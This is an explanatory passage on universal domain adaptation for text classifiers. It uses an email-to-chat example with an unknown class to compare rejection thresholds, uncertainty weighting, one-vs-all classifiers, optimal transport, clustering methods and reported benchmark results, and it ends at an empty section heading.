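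The three scores have different scales, so each needs its own threshold. Kim and colleagues follow a convention from out-of-distribution detection and set each threshold at the 95% point of the sorted scores. They do not say which texts these scores come from, but they almost certainly used source texts. AdSPT flagged 81% of the unknown headlines from 2013 and classified 55% of the shared ones correctly, which would be impossible if the threshold flagged either 5% or 95% of the target headlines.

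To apply the rule, the company could keep 1,000 emails out of training and sort their scores from highest to lowest. The 950th score becomes the threshold, so the classifier accepts about 95% of emails. The company must hold these emails out because a training email is its own nearest training text, which gives it a cosine similarity of 1. If the 950th maximum softmax probability is 0.70, the classifier correctly marks the message about points "unknown", because that message scores 0.67.

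But the 95% applies only to emails. If 35% of the billing and delivery chats score below 0.70 because of their fragments and slang, the classifier rejects 210 of these 600 chats, and shared-class accuracy cannot exceed 65%. The threshold also rises with the classifier's confidence on its own training domain. If fine-tuning pushes 95% of the held-out emails above 0.99, the rule would reject a delivery chat that scores 0.98. Kim and colleagues suspect that unstable thresholds of this kind caused one result in which AdSPT marked nearly everything "unknown".

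Tuning the threshold on the H-score would avoid this, but it requires labelled target texts from both shared and unknown classes, and the task provides none. The labelled emails cannot replace them because none belongs to an unknown class. Fu and colleagues note that a target validation set would also reveal what the "unknown" class consists of. Kim and colleagues therefore treated the best H-score across a range of thresholds as an upper bound on what the recipe can achieve.

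Image researchers have tried to do without such labels. *COCA* (2023) uses normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the source classes S:

U(x) = −(1 / log |S|) Σ_k p_k log p_k

The normalised entropy U(x) runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. In every experiment, the method marks an image "unknown" if U(x) is 0.55 or more. The message about points has a normalised entropy of 0.76, so it would be rejected. However, the effect of a fixed cut-off depends on the number of classes. A prediction split evenly between two classes has a normalised entropy of 0.63 when there are three classes, so it would be rejected, but only 0.14 when there are 150, so it would be accepted.

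*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) instead derives the cut-off from the target images. In each training round, it uses the k-means algorithm to group their normalised entropies into two clusters, each around its own average, and treats the higher-entropy cluster as unknown. For entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, the averages are 0.2 and 0.75, so the boundary lies at 0.475. This rule adjusts to the target domain, but it was built for the open case, where unknown classes certainly exist. In the closed case, k-means would still return two clusters, so the rule would reject the harder texts from shared classes.

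### Turning scores into training weights

In the recipe so far, the score plays no part until adaptation is over. The Universal Adaptation Network (UAN) of You and colleagues computes one during training and uses it to decide how strongly each text takes part in alignment. The domain classifier's loss becomes

L_domain = −mean over emails of w_s(x) log D(x) − mean over chats of w_t(x) log(1 − D(x))

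where D(x) is the probability that the domain classifier gives to "email". A loyalty chat with a weight near zero has almost no effect on this loss, so the encoder gains little by making it resemble an email.

The weights come from two quantities. One is the normalised entropy U(x). The other is the output d(x) of a second domain classifier, which learns to separate emails from chats but takes no part in the adversarial training. It is near 1 for texts that look like emails and near 0 for texts that look like chats. UAN combines the two as follows:

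w_t(x) = d(x) − U(x) for chats

w_s(x) = U(x) − d(x) for emails

The first formula assumes that a chat from a shared class looks more like an email than a loyalty chat does, and that the classifier is more certain of its class. The formula for emails reverses the signs because it assumes that billing emails look more like chats than warranty emails do, and that the classifier is less certain of their class. After training, UAN marks a chat "unknown" if w_t(x) is below a threshold.

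| Chat | Class probabilities | U(x) | d(x) | w_t(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pkg STILL not here??" (delivery) | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| "where did my points go" (loyalty) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.30 | −0.46 |

The weights can range from −1 to 1, and training rescales them to between 0 and 1. With a simple linear rescaling, the delivery chat's weight becomes 0.62 and the loyalty chat's becomes 0.27, so the delivery chat counts more than twice as much.

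This example depends on moderate values of d(x). Fu and colleagues criticise UAN because its second domain classifier is mostly overconfident. Style makes emails and chats easy to separate, so d(x) might well be 0.02 for both messages. The weights would then be −0.34 and −0.74, and would differ only because of the entropy.

*Unveiling Class-Labeling Structure for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2020) measured the weights on images and found that they did not separate shared from source-private classes well. It also questioned the assumption behind w_s, that uncertain target inputs make the predictions for shared source inputs less certain too. UAN flagged no unknown text in Kim and colleagues' tests, but this seems to be simply because they kept the fixed threshold from the image experiments.

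Fu and colleagues replaced these weights in their own method, Calibrated Multiple Uncertainties (CMU). It trains several classifiers on top of the same encoder, with different random starting values, and computes three quantities from their class probabilities:

- w_ent is the entropy, averaged over the classifiers.
- w_conf is the highest class probability, averaged over the classifiers.
- w_cons is the variance of each class's probability across the classifiers, averaged over the classes. It is low when they agree.

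After rescaling the first and third to run from 0 to 1, CMU averages all three:

w_t(x) = [(1 − w_ent) + (1 − w_cons) + w_conf] / 3

A delivery chat with entropy 0.2, disagreement 0.1 and confidence 0.9 gets a weight of 0.87. A loyalty chat with entropy 0.8, disagreement 0.6 and confidence 0.6 gets a weight of 0.40.

The measures are combined because each misses some differences. When there are many classes, entropy barely distinguishes a certain prediction from an even split between two classes. Confidence is 0.5 for both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Fu and colleagues consider the first obviously more uncertain, although its entropy is lower, so even the meaning of "uncertain" is open to dispute. Neither entropy nor confidence helps when a classifier is confidently wrong. If three classifiers each give 0.9 to a different class, their average confidence is 0.9 and their average normalised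 entropy is only 0.36. Both averages would be the same if the classifiers agreed, but w_cons before rescaling would be 0 instead of 0.16.

On the image benchmark Office-31, CMU had an average H-score of 73.1%, about ten points above UAN. Removing entropy lowered the H-score to 69.8%, while removing either confidence or agreement lowered it by less than one point. Adding UAN's domain similarity back in barely changed the result, at 73.2%. Entropy therefore contributed the most of the three, and the domain classifier's output seems to have been unnecessary on images.

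These weights still need a threshold. *OVANet*, a 2021 paper on images by Saito and Saenko, lists the thresholds of both UAN and CMU as "validated" in a comparison of earlier methods. Fu and colleagues tuned CMU's settings by cross-validation and kept them fixed for each dataset. On one image task, CMU's H-score changed little for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.60, so its threshold may need less precise tuning. This does not show that the same range would suit text.

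### Weights from the model they correct

The weights are meant to keep loyalty chats out of alignment, but they are computed from the vectors that alignment changes. Suppose the message about points has some weight when training begins. Alignment moves its vector towards the billing emails, its entropy falls from 0.76 to 0.36, and d(x) rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Its weight is now 0.24, the same as the delivery chat's. The formula uses only the current entropy and d(x), so the message's earlier values no longer count, and its higher weight gives it a larger part in further alignment.

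The opposite error can persist in the same way. A delivery chat in heavy slang may start with high entropy and a low d(x). This gives it a low weight, so alignment does little to move it closer to the delivery emails, and the classifier remains uncertain about it.

CMU's weights for source classes can also cause such errors. The method averages the predicted class probabilities of all target inputs whose w_t is above the threshold, and uses these averages as the class weights. If it accepts only billing and delivery chats and classifies them well, the warranty emails get a weight near zero, as they should. But if it accepts 250 billing chats, 250 delivery chats and 125 loyalty chats that it confidently misclassifies as warranty, the weights become about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The warranty emails are then included in the alignment again, and the loyalty chats can be aligned with them.

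Using several classifiers only partly reduces this dependence. Fu and colleagues argue that diverse classifiers are unlikely to make the same mistake, and they prevent these classifiers from changing the encoder. But the classifiers are all still trained on the same source labels and take the same vectors as input. If the encoder places "where did my points go" among the billing emails, the classifiers may well all label it as billing.

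The labelled emails limit the damage, because the encoder must keep billing, delivery and warranty emails apart throughout training. But they provide no information about where a loyalty chat belongs.

### Predicting which decisions are wrong

A system can also avoid the loop by estimating its uncertainty after training and leaving the encoder unchanged. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) does this for classifiers that must reject unknown classes but do not move to a new domain. It aims to identify which of the classifier's decisions, including rejections, are likely to be wrong.

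The underlying classifier applies a threshold to a similarity score. A frozen BERT and a small trained network turn each text into a unit vector, which the classifier compares with a prototype vector for each known class. It accepts the text as known if the highest cosine similarity, s(x), reaches a threshold τ. A common estimate of uncertainty is the distance to the threshold, |s(x) − τ|, where a text with a small distance counts as uncertain.

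This estimate can miss an important kind of error. A text from a known class may be worded so unusually that it lies far from its class prototype and its score falls far below the threshold. The classifier then wrongly rejects it, and the distance makes the decision look certain. Erlygin and Zaytsev therefore adapt HolUE, a method from face recognition that combines two sources of uncertainty. The first is the position of the vector relative to the known classes, since a text midway between two prototypes is ambiguous. The second is how precisely the text determines its vector, which a separate part of the network learns to estimate as a concentration value κ(x). This value should be low for noisy or oddly phrased texts. A small network then combines both sources into a probability of error.

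To compare such estimates, the researchers remove the most uncertain texts first, up to half of the test set, and track the F1 score on the rest. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) summarises the resulting curve by the area under it:

PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

The oracle removes the wrong decisions first. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than removing texts at random, and a negative value is worse. The tests cover three collections sorted by topic, one sorted by author (PAN), and the user requests in CLINC-150, this time with its out-of-domain requests as the unknown class. The table gives results for a strict threshold, which accepts 10% of unknown texts, and a loose one, which accepts 50%.

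| Collection | Strict: distance to threshold | Strict: HolUE | Loose: distance to threshold | Loose: HolUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| AGNews | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| DBPedia | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| PAN | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| CLINC-150 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

HolUE had its largest advantage at the strict threshold, where the distance to the threshold performed worse than random on three collections. A strict threshold rejects more known texts, so this fits the idea that distance does not detect confident false rejections. At the loose threshold, the advantage almost disappeared on CLINC-150. HolUE also fell behind on AGNews, by 0.41 to 0.42, when the threshold accepted 20% of unknown texts.

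A move from email to chat produces false rejections of unusual wording, and Erlygin and Zaytsev name slang as one cause of a low κ(x). However, their tests don't include such a move. If nearly every chat has a low κ(x), the value no longer helps to pick out the doubtful ones. The company can use HolUE to find decisions that a person should check, but the threshold must already be set. The small network that combines the two sources must also be trained on correct and incorrect decisions about labelled validation texts, some of them from unknown classes. To train it for the chats, the company would need labels it doesn't have, and the lack of those labels is also why the threshold was hard to choose.

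## Can the boundary of each class be learned instead?

The threshold was hard to choose because the labelled emails contain no unknown class. But they do contain many messages that are not about billing, and many that are not about delivery. A classifier can learn from these where each class ends, and label a message "unknown" if it falls outside every class. A second group of methods looks for structure in the chats, either by matching the whole set of chats to the old classes or by grouping similar chats.

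### One yes-or-no classifier per class

Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, built such a classifier for text two years before the universal task existed. DOC stands for Deep Open Classification. It replaces the softmax function with a separate sigmoid function for each class k:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Each p_k is the probability that the text belongs to class k. It doesn't depend on the other classes' scores, so the probabilities need not add up to one. Softmax turns the scores −8, −9 and −10 into a confidence of 0.67, while the sigmoid gives all three classes probabilities below 0.001.

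In training, an email is a positive example for its own class y and a negative example for every other class:

L = −log p_y − Σ_{k≠y} log(1 − p_k)

DOC rejects a text if every p_k lies below the threshold t_k of its class. Otherwise it outputs the class with the highest probability. The natural threshold is 0.5, but training pushes most texts far to one side or the other, and texts from unknown classes can land in the empty space just above 0.5. Shu and colleagues therefore raise the threshold to

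t_k = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_k)

where σ_k measures how far the probabilities of the class's own training texts spread below 1. They treat these probabilities as one half of a normal distribution centred on 1, which makes σ_k² the average of (1 − p_k)². If four delivery emails have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, σ is 0.094 and the threshold is 0.72.

Shu and colleagues trained on a quarter of the classes in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts sorted by topic, and tested on all of them. DOC's macro-F1, with "unknown" counted as one more class, was 82.3% with raised thresholds and 75.9% with every threshold at 0.5. OpenMax, a rejection method from computer vision that builds on softmax, reached 35.7%. When three quarters of the classes were known, DOC did slightly worse with the raised thresholds (86.2%) than with 0.5 (87.4%).

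These test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and DOC does not use unlabelled target texts. The raised thresholds helped most when most classes were unknown, but they also make the classifier more sensitive to changes in wording. A delivery chat with a probability of 0.60 would pass a threshold of 0.5 but fail one of 0.72.

### The nearest wrong class

OVANet, the 2021 image method, also has one yes-or-no classifier per class, but it trains them differently and adapts them to the target domain. Its encoder feeds two parts. The closed-set classifier is an ordinary softmax over the source classes. The open-set classifiers give, for each class k, a probability o_k(x) that the input belongs to it. OVANet computes this from two scores, one for "in the class" and one for "outside", which comes to the same thing as a sigmoid of their difference. The loss for a source input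 x of class y is

L_ova(x, y) = −log o_y(x) − min_{k≠y} log(1 − o_k(x))

The minimum selects the wrong class with the highest probability, called the hardest negative. Suppose a delivery email gets 0.30 from the billing classifier, 0.80 from the delivery classifier and 0.05 from the warranty classifier. Billing is the hardest negative, so the loss is −log 0.80 − log 0.70, or 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. The warranty classifier's output isn't in the loss, so this email doesn't train that classifier.

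*OVANet* explains the choice with cats, dogs and turtles. If the cat classifier mostly sees turtles as negatives, its boundary can settle halfway between cats and turtles, which leaves room for unknown animals on the cat side. Using dogs as negatives forces the boundary closer to the cats. When there are many classes, the easy negatives can also outweigh the hard one in the loss. With 200 classes, 198 easy negatives with a probability of 0.01 each would add 1.99 to a loss like DOC's, over five times the 0.36 from the hard negative above.

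On an image task with 200 source classes, using only the hardest negative raised the H-score from 18.4% to 51.9%. On a task with ten source classes, it raised the H-score from 84.7% to 87.4%. AUROC on the 200-class task rose only from 0.661 to 0.676, so hard negatives hardly improved how well the scores ranked shared inputs above unknown ones. They mostly put the boundary in a better place, which the threshold recipe could not do. The gain on text may be closer to that on the ten-class task, since the source domains in the 2023 text benchmark have only 7 to 21 classes.

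The boundaries so far come only from the source domain. To adapt them, OVANet minimises the entropy of the open-set outputs on unlabelled target inputs:

L_ent(x) = −(1/|S|) Σ_k [o_k log o_k + (1 − o_k) log(1 − o_k)]

The original paper prints this formula as a plain sum but describes an average. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *MLNet*, a later image method built on OVANet, include the factor 1/|S|. Each term is largest when o_k is 0.5 and falls to zero as o_k approaches 0 or 1, so training pushes every output away from 0.5, towards whichever side it is already on. The full loss is

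L = L_class(emails) + L_ova(emails) + 0.1 L_ent(chats)

Minimising the entropy of a softmax would push every chat into one of the old classes. Minimising the entropy of the open-set classifiers instead lets them all move towards "no", so an unknown chat can stay unknown. Leaving out the entropy term lowered the average H-score on the image benchmark Office-31 from 86.5% to 77.9%. The term's weight of 0.1 was chosen from results on one image task and kept for all the others, so it may not suit text.

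At test time, the closed-set classifier picks the most probable class. OVANet outputs that class if its open-set classifier gives a score of at least 0.5, and "unknown" otherwise. The following numbers are invented, with the same closed-set probabilities as before.

| Message | Classifier | Billing | Delivery | Warranty | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pkg STILL not here??" | closed-set | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
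| | open-set | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | delivery |
| "where did my points go" | closed-set | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
| | open-set | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 | unknown |

The closed-set classifier picks delivery for the first message, and OVANet accepts that label because the delivery output is 0.75. The classifier picks billing for the second, but OVANet rejects the message because the billing output is only 0.35. OVANet ignores the other open-set outputs. If the delivery classifier had output 0.60 for the message about points, OVANet would still reject it, while DOC with thresholds of 0.5 would label it as delivery.

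This order can cause errors when the wording changes. If the closed-set classifier mistakes a slangy delivery chat for billing, the billing classifier may rightly reject it, and the chat is labelled "unknown" even though delivery is a shared class. Entropy minimisation can also reinforce early mistakes, much as UAN's training weights could. It raises the billing score of a loyalty message that starts at 0.55 and lowers the delivery score of a delivery chat that starts at 0.45. Lu and colleagues raise the first of these two problems, noting that simple entropy minimisation can turn unknown images into known ones.

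*OVANet* uses the smallest distance between two source classes to estimate where a class ends. This requires compact classes, and new classes that are at least as far from the source classes as the source classes are from each other. The emails may meet neither condition. Billing and delivery share little vocabulary, so a boundary halfway between them could easily enclose questions about loyalty points. More source classes would help, because some would lie closer to billing. In the image tests, rejection of unknown classes improved or stayed level as the number of known classes grew.

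Text classes can also be widely spread out. In the MASSIVE and CLINC-150 pairs, a tight boundary around the source half of a shared class may well exclude the target half, which contains different narrow intents.

### Putting weight on the relevant boundary

MLNet keeps OVANet's two-step decision and adds three training losses. The first pulls each target vector towards its nearest neighbours in the target domain, giving more weight to those that share many of its own neighbours. The second simulates unknown inputs by blending the vectors of a source input and a target input, and trains the open-set classifier for the source input's class to reject the blend. The third raises a class's open-set output where the closed-set classifier gives that class a high probability.

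The blending loss relies on the two inputs usually having different classes, which is doubtful in the running example. If the emails are 40% billing and 40% delivery, and the chats are 30% billing and 30% delivery, a random email and a random chat have the same known class 24% of the time. When both are about billing, MLNet would train the billing classifier to reject their mixture. Lu and colleagues found that blending shrinks the region of the known classes, and they added the third loss to counteract this.

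Santos, Almeida and Almeida (2025), in *E-MLNet*, changed only the entropy term. OVANet and MLNet give all open-set classifiers equal weight for every target input, although most of their boundaries are nowhere near it. E-MLNet multiplies each term by the closed-set probability c_k of the same class:

L_ent(x) = −(1/|S|) Σ_k c_k [o_k log o_k + (1 − o_k) log(1 − o_k)]

For the late parcel in the table above, the entropies of the three open-set outputs are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.20. The delivery classifier accounts for 45% of the original loss and 94% of the weighted loss.

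The table below gives average H-scores in percent, all on images and in the open-partial case.

| Benchmark | OVANet | MLNet | E-MLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Office-Home | 72.3 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| VisDA | 49.6 | 69.9 | 70.3 |
| ImageCLEF | 68.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

Most of the progress since OVANet came from MLNet. E-MLNet improved on MLNet by 1.7 points on ImageCLEF and 0.4 on VisDA, but scored 0.2 lower on each of the other two benchmarks. Santos and colleagues stress consistency more, because E-MLNet did better on 22 of 31 tasks. But two of those 22 are ties when rounded to the one decimal place reported, and 12 are the ImageCLEF tasks. On the other three benchmarks, MLNet won nine tasks and E-MLNet won eight.

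The cause of the gain is also unclear. The weights never exceed one, so they weaken the other terms without strengthening the relevant one. In the parcel example, the loss falls from 0.42 to 0.18. Some of the gain could therefore come from less entropy minimisation overall. Running MLNet with a smaller weight on the entropy term would test this.

Santos and colleagues note that their method depends on the closed-set classifier. Under a severe shift, perhaps from formal emails to slang, the method may concentrate training on the wrong boundary, particularly early on.

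### Moving mass at least cost

The methods so far judge each message separately. Optimal transport considers all of them at once. The usual picture is of heaps of sand and holes to fill. Heap i contains an amount α_i, hole j has room for β_j, and moving one unit of sand from i to j costs C_ij. A plan Q states how much sand Q_ij goes from each heap to each hole. The best plan minimises

Σ_ij Q_ij C_ij

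on condition that every heap is used up and every hole exactly filled. In formulas, Σ_j Q_ij = α_i and Σ_i Q_ij = β_j.

For domain adaptation, the heaps can be chats and the holes source classes, with a low cost for a chat that resembles the class. Take three chats and three classes, and give each of them a mass of 1/3. Let the cost be one minus the cosine similarity:

| Chat | Billing | Delivery | Warranty |
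|---|---|---|---|
| "refund pls" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "pkg STILL not here??" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "where did my points go" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The plan with the smallest average distance sends the refund message to billing, the parcel message to delivery and the points message to warranty. Its average is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.40. The points message is closer to billing, but the refund message already takes up billing's share, and swapping the two would raise the average to 0.53. Ordinary optimal transport thus repeats the mistake of full alignment, because it must assign every chat to a class and give every class its share, even if that class no longer occurs.

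### Matching only part of the mass

Chang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Optimal Transport Framework for Universal Domain Adaptation*, solved this for images with a form called unbalanced optimal transport. Their method, UniOT, represents each source class by a prototype, a vector that the classifier learns for the class. It replaces the strict conditions with penalties. With M_ij for the cosine similarity between target input i and prototype j, it looks for the plan that maximises

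Σ_ij Q_ij M_ij + ε H(Q) − κ [KL(row sums ‖ α) + KL(column sums ‖ β)]

H(Q) is the plan's entropy; including it smooths the plan slightly and allows a fast algorithm. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the transported amounts depart from the intended shares. Chang and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and κ to 0.5 throughout. The plan can now move less than the full share from a chat that resembles no class, or to a class that no chat resembles.

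In the table above, the three matched pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The solution keeps the same pairs, but the amounts now differ. With κ at 0.5 and one chat per class, each amount is almost exactly proportional to exp(M_ij). Rescaled to add up to one, the amounts are 0.42 for the refund message, 0.38 for the parcel and 0.19 for the points.

UniOT compares these amounts with an equal share. During training, for a batch of B inputs, it treats a target input as shared if its largest amount is at least 1/B and the matched class receives at least 1/|S| in total. Both limits are 1/3 here. The refund and parcel messages pass, while the message about points fails both. The network trains on the inputs that pass, using the matched class as a provisional label. At test time, UniOT solves the same problem for all n target inputs together. It gives an input its nearest source class if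 the input's amount is at least 1/n and marks it "unknown" otherwise.

After each step, UniOT also updates the room for each class to 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the amount the class just received. The warranty class received 0.19, so its room shrinks from 0.33 to 0.29 after one step. If few chats continue to match the class, its room should shrink further, which is appropriate for a class that has disappeared.

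An equal share is a risky limit when nothing is unknown, because the amounts add up to one and cannot all be above their average. Suppose all three chats belong to shared classes, one for each class, with similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Their amounts are 0.36, 0.327 and 0.31, so UniOT would reject the last two for falling below one third.

Chang and colleagues therefore add artificial inputs before matching. They count inputs with a similarity above 0.7 as probably shared and the rest as probably private, then add artificial inputs to the smaller group until both are the same size. An artificial private input is the average of a target vector and its farthest prototype. It receives little mass, so the real inputs end up with more than an equal share. This step raised the average H-score on the image benchmark Office-Home from 72.7% to 76.6%. It also reintroduces a preset cut-off, although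 they describe their method as free of predefined thresholds. They found that the exact value mattered little on images, but similarities from a text encoder may have a quite different range.

### Grouping the private classes

UniOT also uses ordinary, balanced transport to group the target inputs among themselves. It creates K additional prototypes at random positions and matches the target inputs to them, with an equal share for each prototype. The equal shares prevent the trivial solution of putting every input in one group. Training then moves each input's vector towards its assigned prototype and makes its assignment agree with its nearest neighbour's.

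K need not equal the number of classes, since one class can occupy several prototypes. In Chang and colleagues' examples, dark backpacks and colourful ones formed separate groups. They set K between 50 and 1,000, depending on the size of the target domain. Without the grouping losses, the H-score fell from 91.1% to 83.6% on Office-31 and from 76.6% to 69.7% on Office-Home. The grouping helps even though UniOT outputs only "unknown" for the private classes, presumably because it trains the encoder to separate them from the shared ones. Giving each prototype an equal share of the mass might cause trouble for rare classes. With 50 prototypes, each share is 2%, so a class that makes up 1% of the chats cannot fill a prototype alone and must share it with other messages.

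UniOT depends on reliable prototypes, but only the differences between similarities matter. If the move from email to chat lowered every similarity by 0.3, the amounts in the example would not change, while a threshold fixed on the emails would fail. This may help explain why UniOT flagged 66% of the unknown headlines from 2013 in the tests by Kim and colleagues, against 25% for OVANet.

An uneven shift is more dangerous. If customers describe late parcels in slang but ask about refunds in ordinary words, only the delivery chats lose similarity, and they may fall below an equal share. The result for one message also depends on the other messages matched with it. A vaguely worded delivery chat may pass among hundreds of loyalty messages but fail among clear delivery messages. A company that must answer chats as they arrive would therefore have to match each new message together with a stored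 sample of older ones.

### Neighbours and clusters

DANCE, the 2020 image method of Saito and colleagues, makes no attempt to match the whole set. It moves each target vector towards whatever lies closest, which may be a source prototype or another target input. For a target vector f_i it computes a probability for every other target vector and every prototype F_j:

p_ij = exp(f_i · F_j / 0.05) / Σ_m exp(f_i · F_m / 0.05)

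Training minimises the entropy of these probabilities. If a message about points has a similarity of 0.80 to another loyalty message and 0.70 to the billing prototype, and nothing else is near, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Minimising their entropy pulls the two loyalty messages together.

A second loss separates known from unknown inputs by the entropy H of the class probabilities. Its boundary ρ is half the maximum entropy, or log|S|/2. The loss pushes H away from ρ, but only when they already differ by more than a margin of 0.5, so that doubtful inputs have no effect. This margin was chosen for image tasks and does not scale with the number of classes. For the three email classes, ρ is 0.55 and the maximum entropy is 1.10. The parcel message has an entropy of 0.39 and the message about points 0.83, so neither affects the loss. With only two source classes, the loss would be zero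 for every input.

Saito and colleagues also tested whether DANCE helps the encoder tell unknown classes from one another. They froze the encoder, trained a new linear classifier on one labelled example per class and measured its accuracy on 50 classes absent from the source domain. Averaged over six image tasks, accuracy was 39.5% with the pretrained encoder, 36.6% after training on source labels and 41.1% with DANCE. Training on source labels thus made the encoder worse at separating new classes, but training with DANCE made it better than the pretrained encoder.

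Domain Consensus Clustering, the image method of Li et al., sorts the target inputs into K clusters with k-means and compares the cluster centres with the mean vectors of the source classes. A cluster and a class match if each is the other's nearest centre in the opposite domain. The loyalty cluster's nearest source class may be billing, but the cluster nearest to the billing emails should be the billing chats, so the match is not mutual and the loyalty cluster counts as private. At test time, the method assigns each input to its nearest cluster centre.

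The number of clusters is unknown, so Li et al. try several values of K and score each one. For each matched pair of a source class and a target cluster, they compute the share of the class's inputs whose nearest target cluster is the matched one, and the share of the cluster's inputs whose nearest source class is the matched one. If these are 3 out of 4 and 2 out of 4, the pair's score is (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625. The method keeps the K with the highest average score. Early in training it tends to choose too many clusters, because small groups of easy inputs match more precisely, but the number settles later.

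Both methods assume that nearby target inputs usually belong to the same class. DANCE also assumes that every input has a useful neighbour, which a message from a very rare new class may not have. The first assumption can easily fail for text. "Where did my points go" and "where did my parcel go" belong to different classes but differ by one word. If the encoder places them close together, DANCE will tend to move them closer still. Clusters may also follow tone or length instead of class, with angry complaints in one and polite questions in another. This is a real possibility, because the pretrained vectors that Uppaal and colleagues tested separated sources far better than topics. DANCE also relies on separate batch normalisation for each domain to remove some of the difference in style, but BERT has no batch normalisation layers.

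The consensus score offers limited protection against such errors. If loyalty messages lie near billing, k-means may put both kinds of chat in one cluster. That cluster would be the nearest one to the billing emails, and billing would be the nearest class to all its chats, including the loyalty messages. The merged cluster could score a perfect 1, higher than a correct split in which a few billing emails fall closer to the loyalty chats. The scores and distances can't reveal the error, but a method that used the class names might detect it, because "billing" poorly describes a question about loyalty points.

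## What happened when these methods were tested on text?

UAN, CMU, OVANet and UniOT all come from image research, and their assumptions about boundaries and clusters could easily fail on text. Kim and colleagues were the first to test this systematically. They used BERT-base as the encoder for every method and trained each method for up to ten epochs on each of eight pairs of domains. They chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on source texts, so training used no target labels. Each result is an average over four runs.

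### The main comparison

Each cell below gives shared-class accuracy, unknown-class accuracy and H-score, in percent. OVANet and UniOT are universal methods. UDALM and AdSPT are closed-set methods with the 95% threshold applied to the softmax score. Kim and colleagues formed the difficulty groups from the PDR and DDS.

| Difficulty | Target domain | UDALM | AdSPT | OVANet | UniOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
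| Easy | HuffPost 2013 | 53 / 58 / 55.2 | 55 / 81 / 65.4 | 65 / 25 / 35.6 | 54 / 66 / 59.1 |
| Easy | CLINC-150 | 75 / 70 / 71.3 | 4 / 99 / 7.6 | 83 / 31 / 45.5 | 64 / 77 / 69.9 |
| Moderate | HuffPost 2014 | 30 / 50 / 36.1 | 30 / 80 / 42.9 | 46 / 34 / 38.6 | 33 / 71 / 45.2 |
| Moderate | HuffPost 2015 | 25 / 62 / 35.6 | 29 / 73 / 40.8 | 44 / 36 / 39.2 | 27 / 76 / 39.8 |
| Moderate | HuffPost 2016 | 29 / 61 / 39.3 | 29 / 83 / 42.6 | 44 / 33 / 38.0 | 33 / 69 / 44.6 |
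| Large domain gap | HuffPost 2017 | 33 / 43 / 37.1 | 36 / 53 / 41.4 | 48 / 35 / 40.5 | 32 / 76 / 44.4 |
| Large domain gap | MASSIVE | 38 / 41 / 39.3 | 37 / 60 / 45.3 | 59 / 39 / 47.1 | 44 / 79 / 56.5 |
| Large category gap | Amazon | 48 / 15 / 22.9 | 30 / 31 / 27.1 | 45 / 42 / 43.4 | 39 / 71 / 49.9 |

Two H-scores for the 2014 headlines differ between the paper's main text and its appendix, and the table uses the appendix values. For OVANet, the main text has 36.0% and the appendix 38.6%. The harmonic mean of its two average accuracies is 39.0%, and an average of H-scores over several runs should be slightly below that, so 38.6% fits. The 36.0% is CMU's H-score on the same headlines and was probably copied by mistake. For UDALM, the main text has 34.1% and the appendix 36.1%, which is closer to the harmonic mean of 37.4%. Neither correction changes which method comes first.

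A closed-set method scored highest on both easy pairs. AdSPT led UniOT by six points on the 2013 headlines. UDALM led UniOT by 1.4 points on CLINC-150, but the standard deviations over the runs were 4.6 and 6.1, so that gap means little. On the three moderate pairs, AdSPT and UniOT were within 2.3 points of each other. On the harder pairs, UniOT led the better closed-set method by 3 points on the 2017 headlines, 11 on MASSIVE and 23 on Amazon. Kim and colleagues conclude that closed-set methods can perform about as well as universal methods when the shift is mild, and that universal methods are better when it is severe.

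UniOT leads on Amazon only because it flagged more of the unknown reviews. It marked 71% of them, compared with 15% for UDALM, but classified fewer reviews in the shared classes correctly. UDALM's threshold was meant to accept 95% of source reviews, but it also accepted 85% of the reviews of unknown products, so its classifier was almost as confident about them as about familiar ones. AdSPT averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 26 points between runs. OVANet and CMU also had an advantage on Amazon, reaching 43.4% and 41.5%.

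On every pair except Amazon, OVANet had the highest shared-class accuracy of the four methods and the lowest unknown-class accuracy. This could mean that its fixed boundary of 0.5 is too lenient for text or that its scores do a poor job of separating known from unknown texts. An AUROC or OSCR curve would show which, but Kim and colleagues report only the two accuracies and the H-score. OVANet's unknown-class accuracy was highest on Amazon, which has 21 source classes, and second highest on MASSIVE, which has 13. The other six pairs have seven source classes each. This fits the earlier finding on images that more known classes produce tighter boundaries, although the evidence comes from only four text collections.

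UniOT led more consistently on images than on text. Chang and colleagues report that it had the best H-score on all four of their image benchmarks, with averages from 52.0% on DomainNet to 91.1% on Office-31. On text, it came first on five of eight pairs, with H-scores from 39.8% to 69.9%.

Even the leading scores are low for practical use. If the company's 600 billing and delivery chats and 400 loyalty chats were as hard to classify as the 2016 headlines, UniOT would handle about 476 of the 1,000 correctly, putting 199 in the right class and correctly marking 277 "unknown". OVANet would get about 400 right, the same number as a program that marks every chat "unknown".

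### UAN and AdSPT

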